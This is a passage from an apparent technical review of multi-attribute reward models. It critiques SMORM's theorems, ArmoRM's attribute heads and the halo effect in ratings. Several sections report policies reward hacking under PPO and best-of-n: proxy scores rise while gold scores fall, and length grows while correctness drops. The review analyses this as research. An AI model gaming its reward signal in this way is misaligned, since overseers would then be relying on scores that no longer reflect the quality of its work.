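But style isn't the whole explanation. The correctness head trained on ratings alone gave the two responses the same average score, although they differed in substance, and reducing the noise from style wouldn't have fixed that. After joint training, the average correctness gap was 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.82. If the gaps roughly follow a bell curve, the head would score the chosen response higher about 70% of the time. This is the most direct evidence that joint training improved the correctness head, but the helpfulness gap was also 0.43, and a head that only tracked overall quality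 would have improved in the same way.

The chosen response is the more detailed one in Easy pairs and the more concise one in Hard pairs, so the verbosity gap should be positive on Easy and negative on Hard. After joint training it was the opposite, −0.30 on Easy and +0.33 on Hard, although complexity had the expected signs. Perhaps the team recorded verbosity as a penalty, which would reverse the sign. If they didn't, the verbosity head was giving higher scores to shorter responses. Pairwise accuracy would not reveal this mistake, and on Hard pairs the mistake would even raise accuracy, because it favours the concise response.

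### Are the ratings separate to begin with?

An attribute head can't learn a distinction that its training ratings don't make. In HelpSteer2, correctness is almost the same rating as helpfulness, and Wang and colleagues found that the two were less alike in HelpSteer, the dataset that preceded it. The table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness:

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
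|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

They think the first two changed because stronger models wrote the newer responses. Once almost every response is coherent, coherence explains little about which ones are helpful, and factual accuracy matters more. The correlations therefore depend on both what the attributes mean and which models wrote the responses.

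These figures don't determine how the other attributes correlate with each other. The correlation between correctness and coherence could be anywhere from about 0.18 to 0.76, given how each correlates with helpfulness.

The figure of 0.94 is surprisingly high, given that annotators' agreement on each of the two ratings was only about 0.79. Averaging three ratings cancels out some individual error, which raises the reliability to roughly

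3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.92.

If the errors in the helpfulness and correctness ratings were independent, the correlation between the ratings could not exceed 0.92, even if the two attributes were identical. The actual correlation is slightly higher. The calculation is rough because it treats kappa as a measure of reliability, but it suggests that annotators who overrated a response's correctness also tended to overrate its helpfulness.

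### The halo effect

Psychologists call this kind of error the halo effect, in which a general impression of something influences judgements of its individual attributes. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920. It is hard to detect from correlations alone, because good responses often really are good in several ways. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests for it with an experiment. A language model rates one attribute of an item, then rates it again after a favourable or unfavourable description of an unrelated attribute is added. If the rating moves in the direction of the description, the model shows a halo effect, because nothing relevant to the rated attribute has changed.

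Several studies find that language model judges blur criteria. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that they tend to give a response similar scores on every dimension even when it is objectively weaker on some, and calls this criteria entanglement bias. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats this as a problem of discriminant validity, in which a score for one quality, such as fluency, partly measures another, such as relevance. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), judges gave an overall preference and separate preferences on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. The style scores correlated perfectly with the overall scores, while the conciseness scores correlated only weakly. These correlations compare average scores for whole models, so they don't show that style decided every individual verdict.

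People are not necessarily better than language models at scoring attributes separately. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared language models with trained human raters on student essays. It first predicted each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the rater and the difficulty of the criterion. It then checked whether a rater who scored an essay higher than predicted on one criterion also did so on the others. It measured halo as the average correlation between criteria in the differences between actual and predicted scores.

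On one set of essays, the language models had a median of 0.19, and the two human raters had values of 0.36 and 0.47. On another set, the models' median was 0.37, and the humans had 0.53 and 0.59. An earlier comparison, in which people and models rated different essays on different criteria, found the opposite. The measure is also unstable, because the same human raters had values between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them without the language models. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

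Sunkavalli's experiment on reducing halo gave a clearer result. When six cheaper models scored each criterion in a separate call, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has its judges consider one criterion at a time by default. UltraFeedback's separate template for each attribute should offer some protection too, but HelpSteer2's annotators rated all five attributes of a response together. Assigning different annotators to different attributes would prevent one person's impression from affecting every rating, but it would cost far more.

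### An audit of ArmoRM's heads

One informal, unreviewed audit tested whether ArmoRM's 19 heads measure the attributes they are named after. The auditor first scored 1,600 responses from HH-RLHF and compared the heads' scores. Of the 171 pairs of heads, 25 had a rank correlation above 0.7. Helpfulness and correctness correlated at 0.94, and complexity and verbosity at 0.77. The 19 heads formed about five groups.

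Yet the heads' weight vectors were nearly orthogonal (at right angles). Two heads with orthogonal weights can still produce correlated scores, because the correlation also depends on how the features vary. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal. If the two features are independent with variances of 9 and 1, each head's score has a variance of 10 and the covariance between the scores is 9 − 1 = 8, so the scores correlate at 8/10 = 0.8.

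The auditor suspects that the overlap comes from the backbone's original training as a language model. It could also plausibly come from preference training, since Wang, Xiong and colleagues fitted the heads to the frozen features of a model that had already learned to predict overall preference.

Next, the auditor tested how often each head gave the higher score to the response that people had preferred. Only one head passed the auditor's 65% threshold on HH-RLHF, while 17 passed it on RewardBench. The two that failed there were complexity and verbosity, at 50% and 54%, but accurate heads for those attributes might well score close to 50% on a test of overall quality. HH-RLHF results are also hard to interpret because the dataset mixes pairs in which annotators chose the more helpful response with pairs in which they chose the less harmful one. In the second kind of pair, the preferred response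 may be a refusal that deserves a low helpfulness score.

The most useful test used pairs from HelpSteer2 in which human ratings differed by at least 2 points on one attribute and by no more than 1 point on each of the others. The table gives the accuracy of five heads as percentages:

| Head | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer2, overall preference | HelpSteer2, pairs that isolate the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
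| Helpfulness | 42.9 | 65.2 | 67.0 |
| Correctness | 44.5 | 64.3 | 64.5 |
| Coherence | 46.9 | 63.7 | 67.1 |
| Complexity | 38.0 | 60.5 | 85.7 |
| Verbosity | 39.0 | 57.8 | 95.0 |

The verbosity head clearly measures verbosity. The evidence for the complexity head is weaker because it comes from only 35 pairs. The correctness head scored the more correct response higher less than two thirds of the time, even when the ratings differed by at least 2 points out of 4. On the roughly 200 pairs that isolated helpfulness, the head labelled safety was more accurate than the helpfulness head (71% versus 67%), but the difference is only eight pairs.

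There are several reasons to treat the audit with caution:

- Its labels include engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, none of which appear in the list of 19 attributes that Wang, Xiong and colleagues published. Some results may therefore belong to different heads from the ones named.
- The auditor treats HelpSteer2 as independent data, but ArmoRM's heads learned partly from the original HelpSteer, which rates the same five attributes.
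- The audit counts 18 heads as valid on overall preference in HelpSteer2, although four of the five in the table fall below its own 65% threshold.
- In another test, classifiers predicted from the backbone's features whether each head's score would be above its median, with 74% to 92% accuracy. This shows little, because the heads compute their scores from those same features.

### Why near-duplicate attributes make preservation easy

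When two attributes are nearly the same, improving one almost always improves the other. In HelpSteer2, responses that are one standard deviation above the mean in helpfulness average about 0.94 standard deviations above the mean in correctness. A policy that learned to produce the dataset's helpful responses more often would therefore also raise its correctness score, and reporting that both attributes improved would add little to reporting that one did. If a developer split helpfulness into ten slightly different ratings, a policy could preserve all ten by improving one thing.

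The most important cases are those in which the attributes differ, such as a response that seems helpful but contains a serious error. Helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.94, so only about 11% of the variation in correctness ratings is independent of helpfulness. This is a typical difference of about 0.4 points on the five-level scale, and some of it is annotator error. A correctness head therefore has little data from which to learn the difference between the two attributes. If the ratings also contain a halo effect, the head's score could rise because a policy's prose became more polished, even though its answers became less accurate. Anyone who used that head to grade the policy would then wrongly conclude that training had preserved correctness.

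A more informative test would use pairs in which the attributes conflict, such as a correct answer in clumsy prose and a fluent answer with a factual error. The correctness head should score the first response higher, and the coherence head should score the second higher. If both heads only reproduced an overall score, they would fail this test because they would always rank the two responses in the same order.

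## Does a high overall score guarantee high attribute scores in theory?

SMORM-F trains the policy on the joint model's overall head and ignores its attribute heads. Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why responses should still score well on the attributes, which they call the implicit multi-attribute effect. According to the theorem, a response with a high overall score can't have a very low mean attribute score. The inequality is sound apart from one approximation, but it bounds only the mean, and the bound can be too loose to rule anything out.

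### The claim and its assumptions

Let f be the backbone's feature vector for a prompt and response, s = w_S · f the overall score, and m the mean of the K attribute heads' scores. Theorem 1 is that, for every prompt and response,

m ≥ c · s − ε,

where c and ε are constants and neither is negative. If c were 0.24 and ε were 0.5, a response with an overall score of 5 would have a mean attribute score of at least 0.7. The proof shifts the ratings so that the average rating is 0, so this would be 0.7 points above average.

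The theorem has three assumptions:

- Bounded features: no feature vector is longer than some number B.
- Positive-definite covariances: the feature differences between chosen and rejected responses vary in every direction of the feature space, and so do the features of the rated responses.
- Non-negative summed correlation: Σₖ αₖ ≥ 0, where αₖ = μ · wₖ. Here μ is the average of f_chosen − f_rejected over the preference pairs, and wₖ is the weight vector of attribute head k.

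It also assumes that both sets of heads have reached the lowest possible loss on unlimited data.

In the third assumption, μ · wₖ is the average amount by which attribute head k scores the chosen response above the rejected one. The assumption is that these average gaps add up to zero or more. Zhang and colleagues describe αₖ as a covariance between the ratings and the overall score, but that is correct only if the pairs and the rated responses have the same covariance matrix. In either form the assumption is mild, since people usually prefer responses that are better in several ways, but it doesn't require every gap to be positive.

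### How the proof works

The overall head learns with the Bradley–Terry loss, which has no simple formula for its best weights. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a squared loss that pushes the gap between chosen and rejected responses towards 1:

average of (w_S · (f_chosen − f_rejected) − 1)².

Both sets of heads are now least-squares problems with exact solutions:

w_S = Σ_S⁻¹ μ and wₖ = Σ_M⁻¹ Cₖ.

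Σ_S is the covariance matrix of the feature differences, computed without subtracting the mean, and Σ_M is the corresponding matrix for the rated responses. Cₖ is the average, over the rated responses, of each response's feature vector multiplied by its rating on attribute k.

The next step splits each attribute head's weights into a multiple of the overall head's weights and a remainder:

wₖ = βₖ · w_S + eₖ, where βₖ = (μ · wₖ) / (μ · w_S).

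The slope βₖ is the average gap on attribute k divided by the average gap in overall score. If chosen responses beat rejected ones by 0.8 on the overall head and by 0.4 on the helpfulness head, helpfulness has a slope of 0.5. This choice of slope leaves a remainder that scores chosen and rejected responses equally on average, since μ · eₖ = 0. Applying the weights to a response's features gives

score on attribute k = βₖ · s + eₖ · f.

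The mean of the K slopes is the theorem's c. Only the remainder is left to bound. Zhang and colleagues first rescale the features so that their differences have the same variance in every direction, which turns the K remainders into a matrix E. Since a feature vector has length at most B, its rescaled length is at most B/√λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_S, meaning the variance in the direction where the differences vary least. This gives

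ε = ‖E‖ · B / √λ,

where ‖E‖ is the most by which E can stretch a vector. In the worst case, the remainder subtracts all of ε from the mean attribute score.

### The mean can rise while correctness falls

This example uses invented slopes for the five HelpSteer2 attributes. The last column gives the change in each attribute's score when the overall score rises by 2 points and the remainders stay the same.

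| Attribute | Slope | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| Correctness | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Coherence | 0.1 | +0.2 |
| Complexity | 0.4 | +0.8 |
| Verbosity | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| Mean | 0.24 | +0.48 |

These slopes add up to 1.2, so they satisfy the third assumption. They could arise if annotators often preferred a long, confident answer to a shorter one with fewer mistakes. The theorem's lower bound on the mean would then rise with the overall score, while the correctness score would fall by 0.3 points for every point the overall score gained.

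Most of the increase in the mean comes from complexity and verbosity, which contribute 0.9 of the total slope of 1.2. If the developer counted verbosity as a fault and reversed its sign, the mean slope would drop from 0.24 to 0.04. The guarantee therefore depends largely on counting verbosity as a merit.

The proof could have produced a result for each attribute, since it splits every head separately before averaging. An attribute's lower bound rises with the overall score if its slope is positive, but if its slope is negative, its upper bound falls. In the example, a high enough overall score would therefore guarantee a low correctness score. For the theorem to hold for every attribute, every slope would need to be positive. A developer can check this by averaging each head's score gap over the preference pairs, which takes very little compute once the model is trained.

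Even positive slopes would not guarantee that a policy improves on every attribute. When training changes the policy, the average score on an attribute changes by its slope times the change in overall score, plus the change in the average remainder. In the preference data, the average remainder is the same for chosen and rejected responses, but the policy may write responses quite unlike those in the data. If its new style lowers the average correctness remainder by more than the slope term adds, the average correctness score falls.

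### A guarantee can be true and empty

For linear heads on bounded features, the inequality m ≥ c · s − ε holds for any c if ε is large enough, because m − c · s is a weighted sum of bounded features and therefore has a lower bound. For example, if the mean attribute score were the negative of the overall score (m = −s) and the overall score never exceeded 10, then m ≥ 0.24 · s − 12.4 would hold for every response, even though raising the overall score would always lower the mean attribute score. The third assumption rules out this case by fixing how c is calculated, but the strength of the guarantee still depends on how small ε is.

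ε grows as the smallest eigenvalue shrinks. The following table is for a response with an overall score of 2, using B = 10, ‖E‖ = 0.2 and c = 0.24.

| Smallest eigenvalue | ε | Floor on the mean attribute score | Overall score needed for an average floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1.52 | 8.3 |
| 0.25 | 4 | −3.52 | 16.7 |
| 0.01 | 20 | −19.52 | 83.3 |

If ratings run from 0 to 4 and average 2, the lowest possible rating is 2 points below average. The floors in the last two rows are lower than that, so they don't rule out any rating on the scale. Even in the first row, the response could be rated nearly as low as the scale allows.

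The overall scores in the last column are also much larger than they may appear. With the squared loss, the average gap in overall score between chosen and rejected responses can't exceed 1 point. In the first row, a response would need an overall score at least eight times that average gap to guarantee even an average mean attribute score.

Real backbones probably have very small eigenvalues. A feature that records only the topic of the prompt is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the difference. A direction made up only of such features has an eigenvalue of zero, which would violate the second assumption. Zhang and colleagues defend that assumption by pointing out that the feature space has more dimensions than the intrinsic rank of the data, but the data vary little or not at all along the surplus dimensions, so this is a reason to expect small eigenvalues.

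Some of the growth in ε comes from the proof method. Multiplying the length of the remainder's weight vector by B gives a valid bound that is never larger and doesn't contain the eigenvalue. This would help when the remainder lies mostly in directions where the features vary a lot. But it would still be a worst case over every feature vector of length B, including many that no response produces. Zhang and colleagues don't estimate c or ε for a trained model, so it's unclear whether either version of the bound rules out any response in practice.

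### A higher floor is not a higher score

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the theorem that if response B has a higher overall score than response A, then B has a higher lower bound on its mean attribute score. This is correct when c is positive, but it doesn't follow that B has better attributes.

Suppose c = 0.24 and ε = 2 again, and A has an overall score of 2 and B a score of 4. The remainder can raise or lower the mean attribute score by up to 2 points, so A's mean can be anywhere from −1.52 to 2.48, and B's from −1.04 to 2.96. A's mean could therefore be 1.5 and B's 0.5, even though B has the higher overall score and the higher lowest possible mean.

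The ranges stop overlapping only when the overall scores differ by more than 2ε/c, which is about 16.7 points here. Below that difference, the theorem doesn't determine which response has the better mean.

Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to explain why SMORM-F, which trains the policy on the overall head, does about as well as training on the average of both kinds of score. That would be a good explanation if ε were small, because the overall score would then nearly determine the mean attribute score. With a large ε, the similar results would need another explanation, such as the heads happening to be well correlated on the responses the policy generates.

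### Replacing the logistic loss

Zhang and colleagues justify the squared loss by claiming that all losses in a broad class give weights in the same direction. They cite *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006), which relates the risk under a convex loss to the rate of classification errors but does not address whether two losses give a linear head weights in the same direction.

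Heads trained with the logistic loss and the squared loss generally weight features in different proportions. Suppose half the pairs differ only in feature 1, and the response with more of it wins 75% of the time. The other half differ only in feature 2, and the response with more of it wins 95% of the time. All the differences have size 1. The logistic loss gives the features weights of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, a ratio of 2.7. The squared loss gives them weights of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, a ratio of 1.8, so the two heads would rank some responses differently.

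The claim holds when the features follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. *Scalable Approximations for Generalized Linear Problems* (Erdogdu, Bayati and Dicker, 2016) shows that the best logistic weights are then an exact multiple of the least-squares weights. A developer can make the mean zero by randomising which response in each pair comes first, but the Gaussian requirement is a real restriction. For a wider class of distributions, Erdogdu and colleagues show that the weights are approximately proportional, with an error in each weight that shrinks in proportion to the number of features. Backbones have thousands of features, so the approximation may be quite good.

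The general form of the theorem doesn't depend on this step. The proof could split the attribute weights along the overall weights that the logistic loss actually produces, though the values of c and ε would change.

### Dividing the error by K

In the July 2025 version, the proof in the appendix ends with a stronger inequality than the theorem in the main text. The proof's inequality, m ≥ c · s − ε/K, divides the error by the number of attributes, K. But ε limits the Euclidean length of the vector of K remainders, which only limits the size of their average to ε/√K.

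For example, suppose all five remainders are −1, so their average is also −1. Suppose ε equals their length as a vector, which is √5, or about 2.24. The appendix's bound wrongly puts the average no lower than −2.24/5, or about −0.45. Dividing by √5 instead gives the correct limit of −1. This worst case occurs when every attribute has the same negative remainder.

The theorem in the main text still holds because it subtracts all of ε, which is more than it needs to. The corrected division makes the bound somewhat tighter. In the last row of the earlier table, the error would fall from 20 to 8.9, and the floor would rise from −19.52 to −8.46, still far below the lowest possible rating.

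### What happens without attribute heads

After the proof, Zhang and colleagues add a remark about "pure-SORM failure", the failure of a reward model with only an overall head. For a model without trained attribute heads, they set Cₖ to zero for every attribute, which makes c zero, so the floor no longer rises with the overall score. They take this to show that the link between overall score and attributes disappears without joint training.

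But Cₖ is an average over features and ratings, and a developer's decision not to use it doesn't make it zero. Setting it to zero gives attribute heads that output zero for every response. The remark is therefore about heads that measure nothing, and it doesn't show whether an ordinary overall head favours responses that are correct and coherent.

A fairer comparison would use an ordinary reward model, freezing its backbone and then fitting attribute heads to its features, as Wang, Xiong and colleagues did for ArmoRM. Theorem 1 would apply to that model too, with a positive c if chosen responses scored higher on the fitted heads on average. The proof doesn't require the backbone to be trained jointly with all the heads. Joint training might produce a larger c or a smaller ε, but the theorem can't show this because it doesn't compare backbones.

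The bound also applies only to predicted scores. It holds for every response, including unusual ones that a policy discovers during training, because the only property of a response it uses is the maximum length of its features. But it doesn't guarantee that the heads score those responses accurately. If invented references cause the backbone to give a false answer features similar to those of a well-researched one, both the overall score and the correctness score may rise while the inequality still holds.

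### From score errors to preference errors

In Theorem 2, Zhang and colleagues claim that joint training gives both sets of heads a lower mean squared error than training either alone, a comparison that Theorem 1 leaves out. But the overall head is supposed to rank pairs, so they first prove a lemma that connects errors in scores to errors in preferences.

Lemma 1 uses the shape of the sigmoid function σ, whose slope is never more than 1/4. If the predicted gap between two responses is off by 1 point, the predicted probability that one beats the other is off by at most 0.25. The lemma then bounds the average error in probability by

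¼ · √(2 × mean squared error of the scores).

The factor of 2 is too small when the errors on two responses have opposite signs. Suppose the true scores are 0 for A and 1 for B, but the predicted scores are 1 for A and 0 for B. The mean squared error is 1, so the lemma would limit the error in probability to 0.35. But the true probability that A wins is 0.27 and the predicted probability is 0.73, an error of 0.46. Replacing the 2 with a 4 makes the lemma correct in general, so the mistake affects only the constant.

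Low error in the scores is sufficient for accurate preferences but not necessary, because preferences depend only on the gaps between scores. A head that scored everything 10 points too high would have a mean squared error of 100 and make no preference errors. The mean squared error of an overall head therefore means little unless the scale has a fixed zero point. Score gaps don't depend on the zero point, and *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that if rewards stay within a fixed range, small errors in preference probabilities imply small errors in the gaps.

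### Why joint training should reduce error

The argument for Theorem 2 uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine a model's parameters. If a small change in a parameter makes the observed data much less likely, the data contain a lot of information about that parameter. With enough data, the variance of the best estimate is approximately the inverse of the total information.

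For ratings with Gaussian noise, each rating of a response on attribute k contributes

(1/σₖ²) · g gᵀ,

where σₖ² is the variance of the noise and g is the gradient, which records how much the predicted score changes with each backbone parameter. These contributions are never negative. Adding attribute ratings to the overall judgements can therefore increase the information about the shared backbone or leave it unchanged, but can't reduce it. More information means less variance in the backbone, and so less error in the scores that the heads compute from it.

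For example, suppose a backbone has one parameter, and 100 overall scores each have a gradient of 1 and a noise variance of 1. The scores contribute 100 units of information, so the parameter estimate has a variance of 1/100 = 0.01. Fifty attribute ratings with the same gradient and a noise variance of 0.5 add another 100 units, which halves the variance to 0.005.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the attributes are positively related to overall quality, which ensures that the gradients overlap. The sign of the gradient doesn't matter, because the gradient is squared. In the example, ratings with a gradient of −1 would add the same 100 units, while ratings with a gradient of 0 would add none. An attribute that reliably gets worse as overall quality improves could therefore be as informative as one that gets better. But two attributes can be positively related in the data and still depend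 on different backbone parameters, in which case the model would learn little about one from ratings of the other.

### Where the argument for Theorem 2 is incomplete

The proof treats the heads' weights as known, although training has to learn them. If the overall score depends on a parameter θ, and an attribute score equals w · θ with w also unknown, the attribute ratings determine only the product w · θ, so they don't help estimate θ. With many features and several attributes, the ratings can still help because they show which combinations of features matter, but the benefit is smaller than with known weights.

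The variance formula also requires the information matrix to be invertible. For a 7-billion-parameter backbone, 40,000 pairs and roughly 100,000 ratings provide information about at most 140,000 directions in parameter space, one per item. The information in all other directions is zero, so the matrix has no inverse. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) adds an explicit assumption that makes the matrix invertible. For the joint model, this gap weakens the proof but doesn't make the conclusion implausible, because a network can predict well even when the data don't determine all its parameters.

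Preference pairs also don't follow the Gaussian formula. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) derives the information in one comparison as σ(1 − σ), where σ is the predicted probability that the first response wins. This is 0.25 for two evenly matched responses, but only 0.018 when their scores differ by 4 points. The main argument still holds because the information from pairs can still be added to the information from ratings.

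The most important assumption is that the model is well specified, meaning that a single backbone can represent the truth about both tasks. Zhang and colleagues assume that the predictions have about zero bias, given sufficient model capacity and optimisation, and compare only their variance. If the tasks require different features and the backbone cannot represent both sets fully, joint training can add bias.

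Suppose the one-parameter backbone needs a value of 1 to predict overall quality and 0.6 to predict an attribute. Each task has n observations with a noise variance of 1. Training on overall quality alone gives an error of 1/n. Joint training settles near 0.8, with a variance of 1/(2n) and a squared bias of 0.04. (These errors leave out the noise in new labels, which is the same for both.)

| Observations per task | Error, overall quality alone | Error, joint training |
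|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.045 |

With 10 observations, the extra data are worth the compromise, but with 100 they make the overall score much less accurate. Theorem 2 applies in the limit of very large datasets, where even a small permanent bias outweighs any reduction in variance.

The weights on the two losses also matter. The theorem assumes maximum-likelihood training, which weights each rating by the inverse of its noise variance, while the joint model adds its losses unweighted by default. When Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on the attribute loss, both sets of heads beat their separately trained counterparts at weights of 0.1 and 1. The overall head did slightly worse on RewardBench than one trained separately when the weight was 10, and the attribute heads did slightly worse than heads trained on ratings alone when it was 0.01.

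## What happens to each attribute when a policy is trained on the overall score?

Zhang and colleagues trained policies on their joint model and on several competing reward models, and tracked the gold score and the five HelpSteer2 attributes. All five attributes rose when the reward came from the joint model's overall head, but only complexity and verbosity rose when it came from an ordinary overall head. The joint model's own heads did the grading, so it matters whether studies with other graders find the same result.

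### How the policies were trained and tested

The policy in every run was gemma-2B-it, a 2-billion-parameter chat model from Google. PPO training made one pass over 20,000 prompts from Unified-Feedback, with another 1,000 prompts held out for testing. In the best-of-n runs, the original gemma-2B-it answered the test prompts, with n ranging from 1 to 405. The gold score came from a 7-billion-parameter preference model trained on all of Unified-Feedback.

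Both settings used Unified-Feedback prompts for the policy and differed only in the training data for the proxy reward models. In the in-distribution setting, the proxies were trained on 20,000 Unified-Feedback pairs. In the out-of-distribution setting, they were trained on Skywork80K, another collection of preference pairs, and then scored responses to unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The out-of-distribution setting is the better test because the in-distribution proxies were trained on part of the gold model's training data, so they may share some of its mistakes.

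The PPO runs had no KL penalty, which makes reward hacking easier to provoke. That is useful in a stress test, but a developer who uses a penalty might see smaller differences between reward models.

### Gold scores

On familiar prompts, when PPO trained the policy against the ordinary overall head, the gold score rose slowly and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With GRM, a reward model that is still trained to generate text while it learns to score, the gold score rose quickly and then also fell. With the joint model, it rose throughout, whether the reward came from the overall head alone (SMORM-F) or from the average of both kinds of head (SMORM-M). Best-of-n gave a similar ranking. As n increased, the gold score fell with the ordinary head, levelled off with GRM, and kept rising with the joint model.

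For unfamiliar prompts, the team added two more competitors. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is a reward model that separates quality from length. The other competitor averaged the scores of an overall model and an attribute model, which were trained separately.

| Reward (2-billion-parameter reward models) | Gold score under PPO | Gold score in best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| GRM | Rose | Fell |
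| ODIN | Fell | Rose modestly |
| Separate models, averaged | Rose steadily | Worse than the ordinary overall head |
| Joint model, overall head only | Well above the others | Well above the others |
| Joint model, both sets of heads | Similar to overall head only | Similar to overall head only |

Attribute scores from a weak model can do harm, as the separate models show. Suppose the overall model correctly scores one response 0.6 points above another, while the attribute model wrongly scores it 0.8 points below. The average difference is then −0.1, so best-of-n keeps the worse response. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that the averaged models beat GRM and ODIN in both tests. If that is right, the ordinary overall head must also have beaten GRM and ODIN in best-of-n, although both were designed to resist reward hacking.

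The reward model's size also mattered. With reward models built on Mistral 7B, neither the ordinary head nor GRM showed clear reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts, though the joint model still had the higher gold scores. Some of the ordinary head's failure may therefore be a weakness of small reward models, which would fit Gao and colleagues' findings on proxy size.

### Which attributes rose and which fell

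To understand the gold scores, Zhang and colleagues used the joint model's attribute heads to score responses from the policies in the PPO runs on unfamiliar prompts.

| Attribute | Policy trained on an ordinary overall head | Policy trained on the joint model's overall head |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Fell | Rose |
| Correctness | Fell | Rose |
| Coherence | Fell | Rose |
| Complexity | Rose | Rose |
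| Verbosity | Rose | Rose |

The pattern in the middle column is plausible. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style, and lists length bias among its known difficulties. To illustrate the change in format, he compares an early model's one-sentence answer about sleeping better with a long answer that has headings, numbered steps and bullet points. Training on a reward model that scores the longer format higher, regardless of the quality of the advice, would increase complexity and verbosity first.

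The two columns aren't equally trustworthy. The ordinary overall head has its own backbone, so the attribute scores for the policy trained on it come from a separate model. The joint model's overall head shares a backbone with the attribute heads used to score both policies. If PPO found responses that exploited errors in that backbone, every head on it could score them too highly. The finding that an ordinary overall head let three attributes fall is therefore better supported than the finding that the joint model's overall head raised all five. Attribute heads on a different backbone could have scored both policies on equal terms, and human ratings would have been better still.

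Although all five scores rose, the rise in verbosity is not necessarily an improvement. The RM-Bench results also left it unclear whether a higher score from the verbosity head means a longer response. The average word count of each policy's responses would show whether it does.

### How GPT-4o judged the policies

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare responses from the finished policies on 500 Unified-Feedback prompts:

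| Reward model's training data | Opponent of SMORM-F | Win (%) | Tie (%) | Loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 | Ordinary overall head | 75.7 | 0.5 | 23.8 |
| 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 | GRM | 69.5 | 0.4 | 30.1 |
| 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback | Ordinary overall head | 71.3 | 0.7 | 28.0 |
| 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback | GRM | 65.7 | 0.7 | 33.6 |

These margins are too large to be explained by chance, since the standard error of a win rate on 500 prompts is about 2 points. The smaller margins in the lower half of the table might mean that attribute ratings help less when preference pairs are plentiful, but the source of the ratings changed too, and a drop of 4 points could be noise.

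GPT-4o is a more independent grader than the joint model's own heads, but it gave only one score for overall quality, so its verdicts don't show which attributes improved. Its instructions listed harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail as qualities to rate, then listed depth and level of detail again among the things to consider, so a policy could score higher by writing more. The ordinary head's policy may have had the same advantage, since its verbosity and complexity scores had also risen in the attribute test. It's hard to say which policy benefited more without the response lengths.

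### Attribute labels in the reward model, or attributes in the objective?

All of these policies were trained on a single overall score, so the experiments provide much more evidence about how to train a reward model than about what a policy should be trained to maximize.

The ordinary overall head and SMORM-F both give the policy only an overall score, but SMORM-F's reward model backbone was also trained on attribute ratings. The out-of-distribution runs isolate the effect of those ratings well, because the joint model got extra ratings but no extra text. The in-distribution runs and the GPT-4o comparisons isolate it less well, because the joint model learned from HelpSteer2 or UltraFeedback responses that the ordinary head's training data may not have included. Some of its advantage there may come from the extra text.

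SMORM-M adds the attribute scores to the reward that SMORM-F uses, but this made little difference. Zhang and colleagues explain the result with their theorem about the overall head, but the relative spread of the scores could also explain it. If the overall head's scores vary much more than the attribute mean, the two rewards are nearly the same, and the two policies would turn out alike regardless of how well the attribute heads worked.

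These comparisons didn't include a policy trained on the attribute mean alone, or one whose objective kept the attributes separate. The results therefore support adding attribute ratings to reward-model training, at least for small models, but don't show whether a policy trained on separate attributes would have done better than SMORM-F.

### An overall preference reward and three kinds of error

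*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared an overall reward with separate attribute rewards, and people marked the errors in the resulting answers. The policy wrote long answers to ambiguous factual questions, using passages supplied with each question. It was T5-large, a small model by current standards. It first learned from 1,000 human-written answers and was then trained further using PPO with a KL penalty.

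Annotators looked for three kinds of error in the policy's early answers:

- Relevance errors: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, recorded for each part of a sentence.
- Factual errors: claims that are wrong or that the passages don't support, recorded for each sentence.
- Completeness errors: missing information, recorded for the whole answer.

The team trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. The same group of annotators also chose the better answer in each pair after considering every error they could find, and the team used these choices to train an ordinary overall reward model. Both kinds of annotation took about the same time, roughly six minutes per question.

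The table gives test-set scores from the three attribute reward models. For relevance and factuality, the score is the percentage of text segments that the model classified as free of that type of error. Completeness scores have no natural scale, but higher is better.

| Policy | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 51.3 | 74.9 | −0.053 |
| Trained on the overall preference reward | 48.2 | 78.1 | 0.101 |
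| Trained on the three attribute rewards | 51.3 | 81.6 | 0.139 |

Training on the overall reward raised scores on two attributes and lowered the third, which contradicts the claim about every attribute. The attribute models were used to score this policy but not to train it, as was the case with the joint model's heads and the ordinary-head policy. Human annotators then checked answers to 200 test questions and found the same pattern. Training on overall preferences had greatly reduced factual errors, but the answers contained more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text than before.

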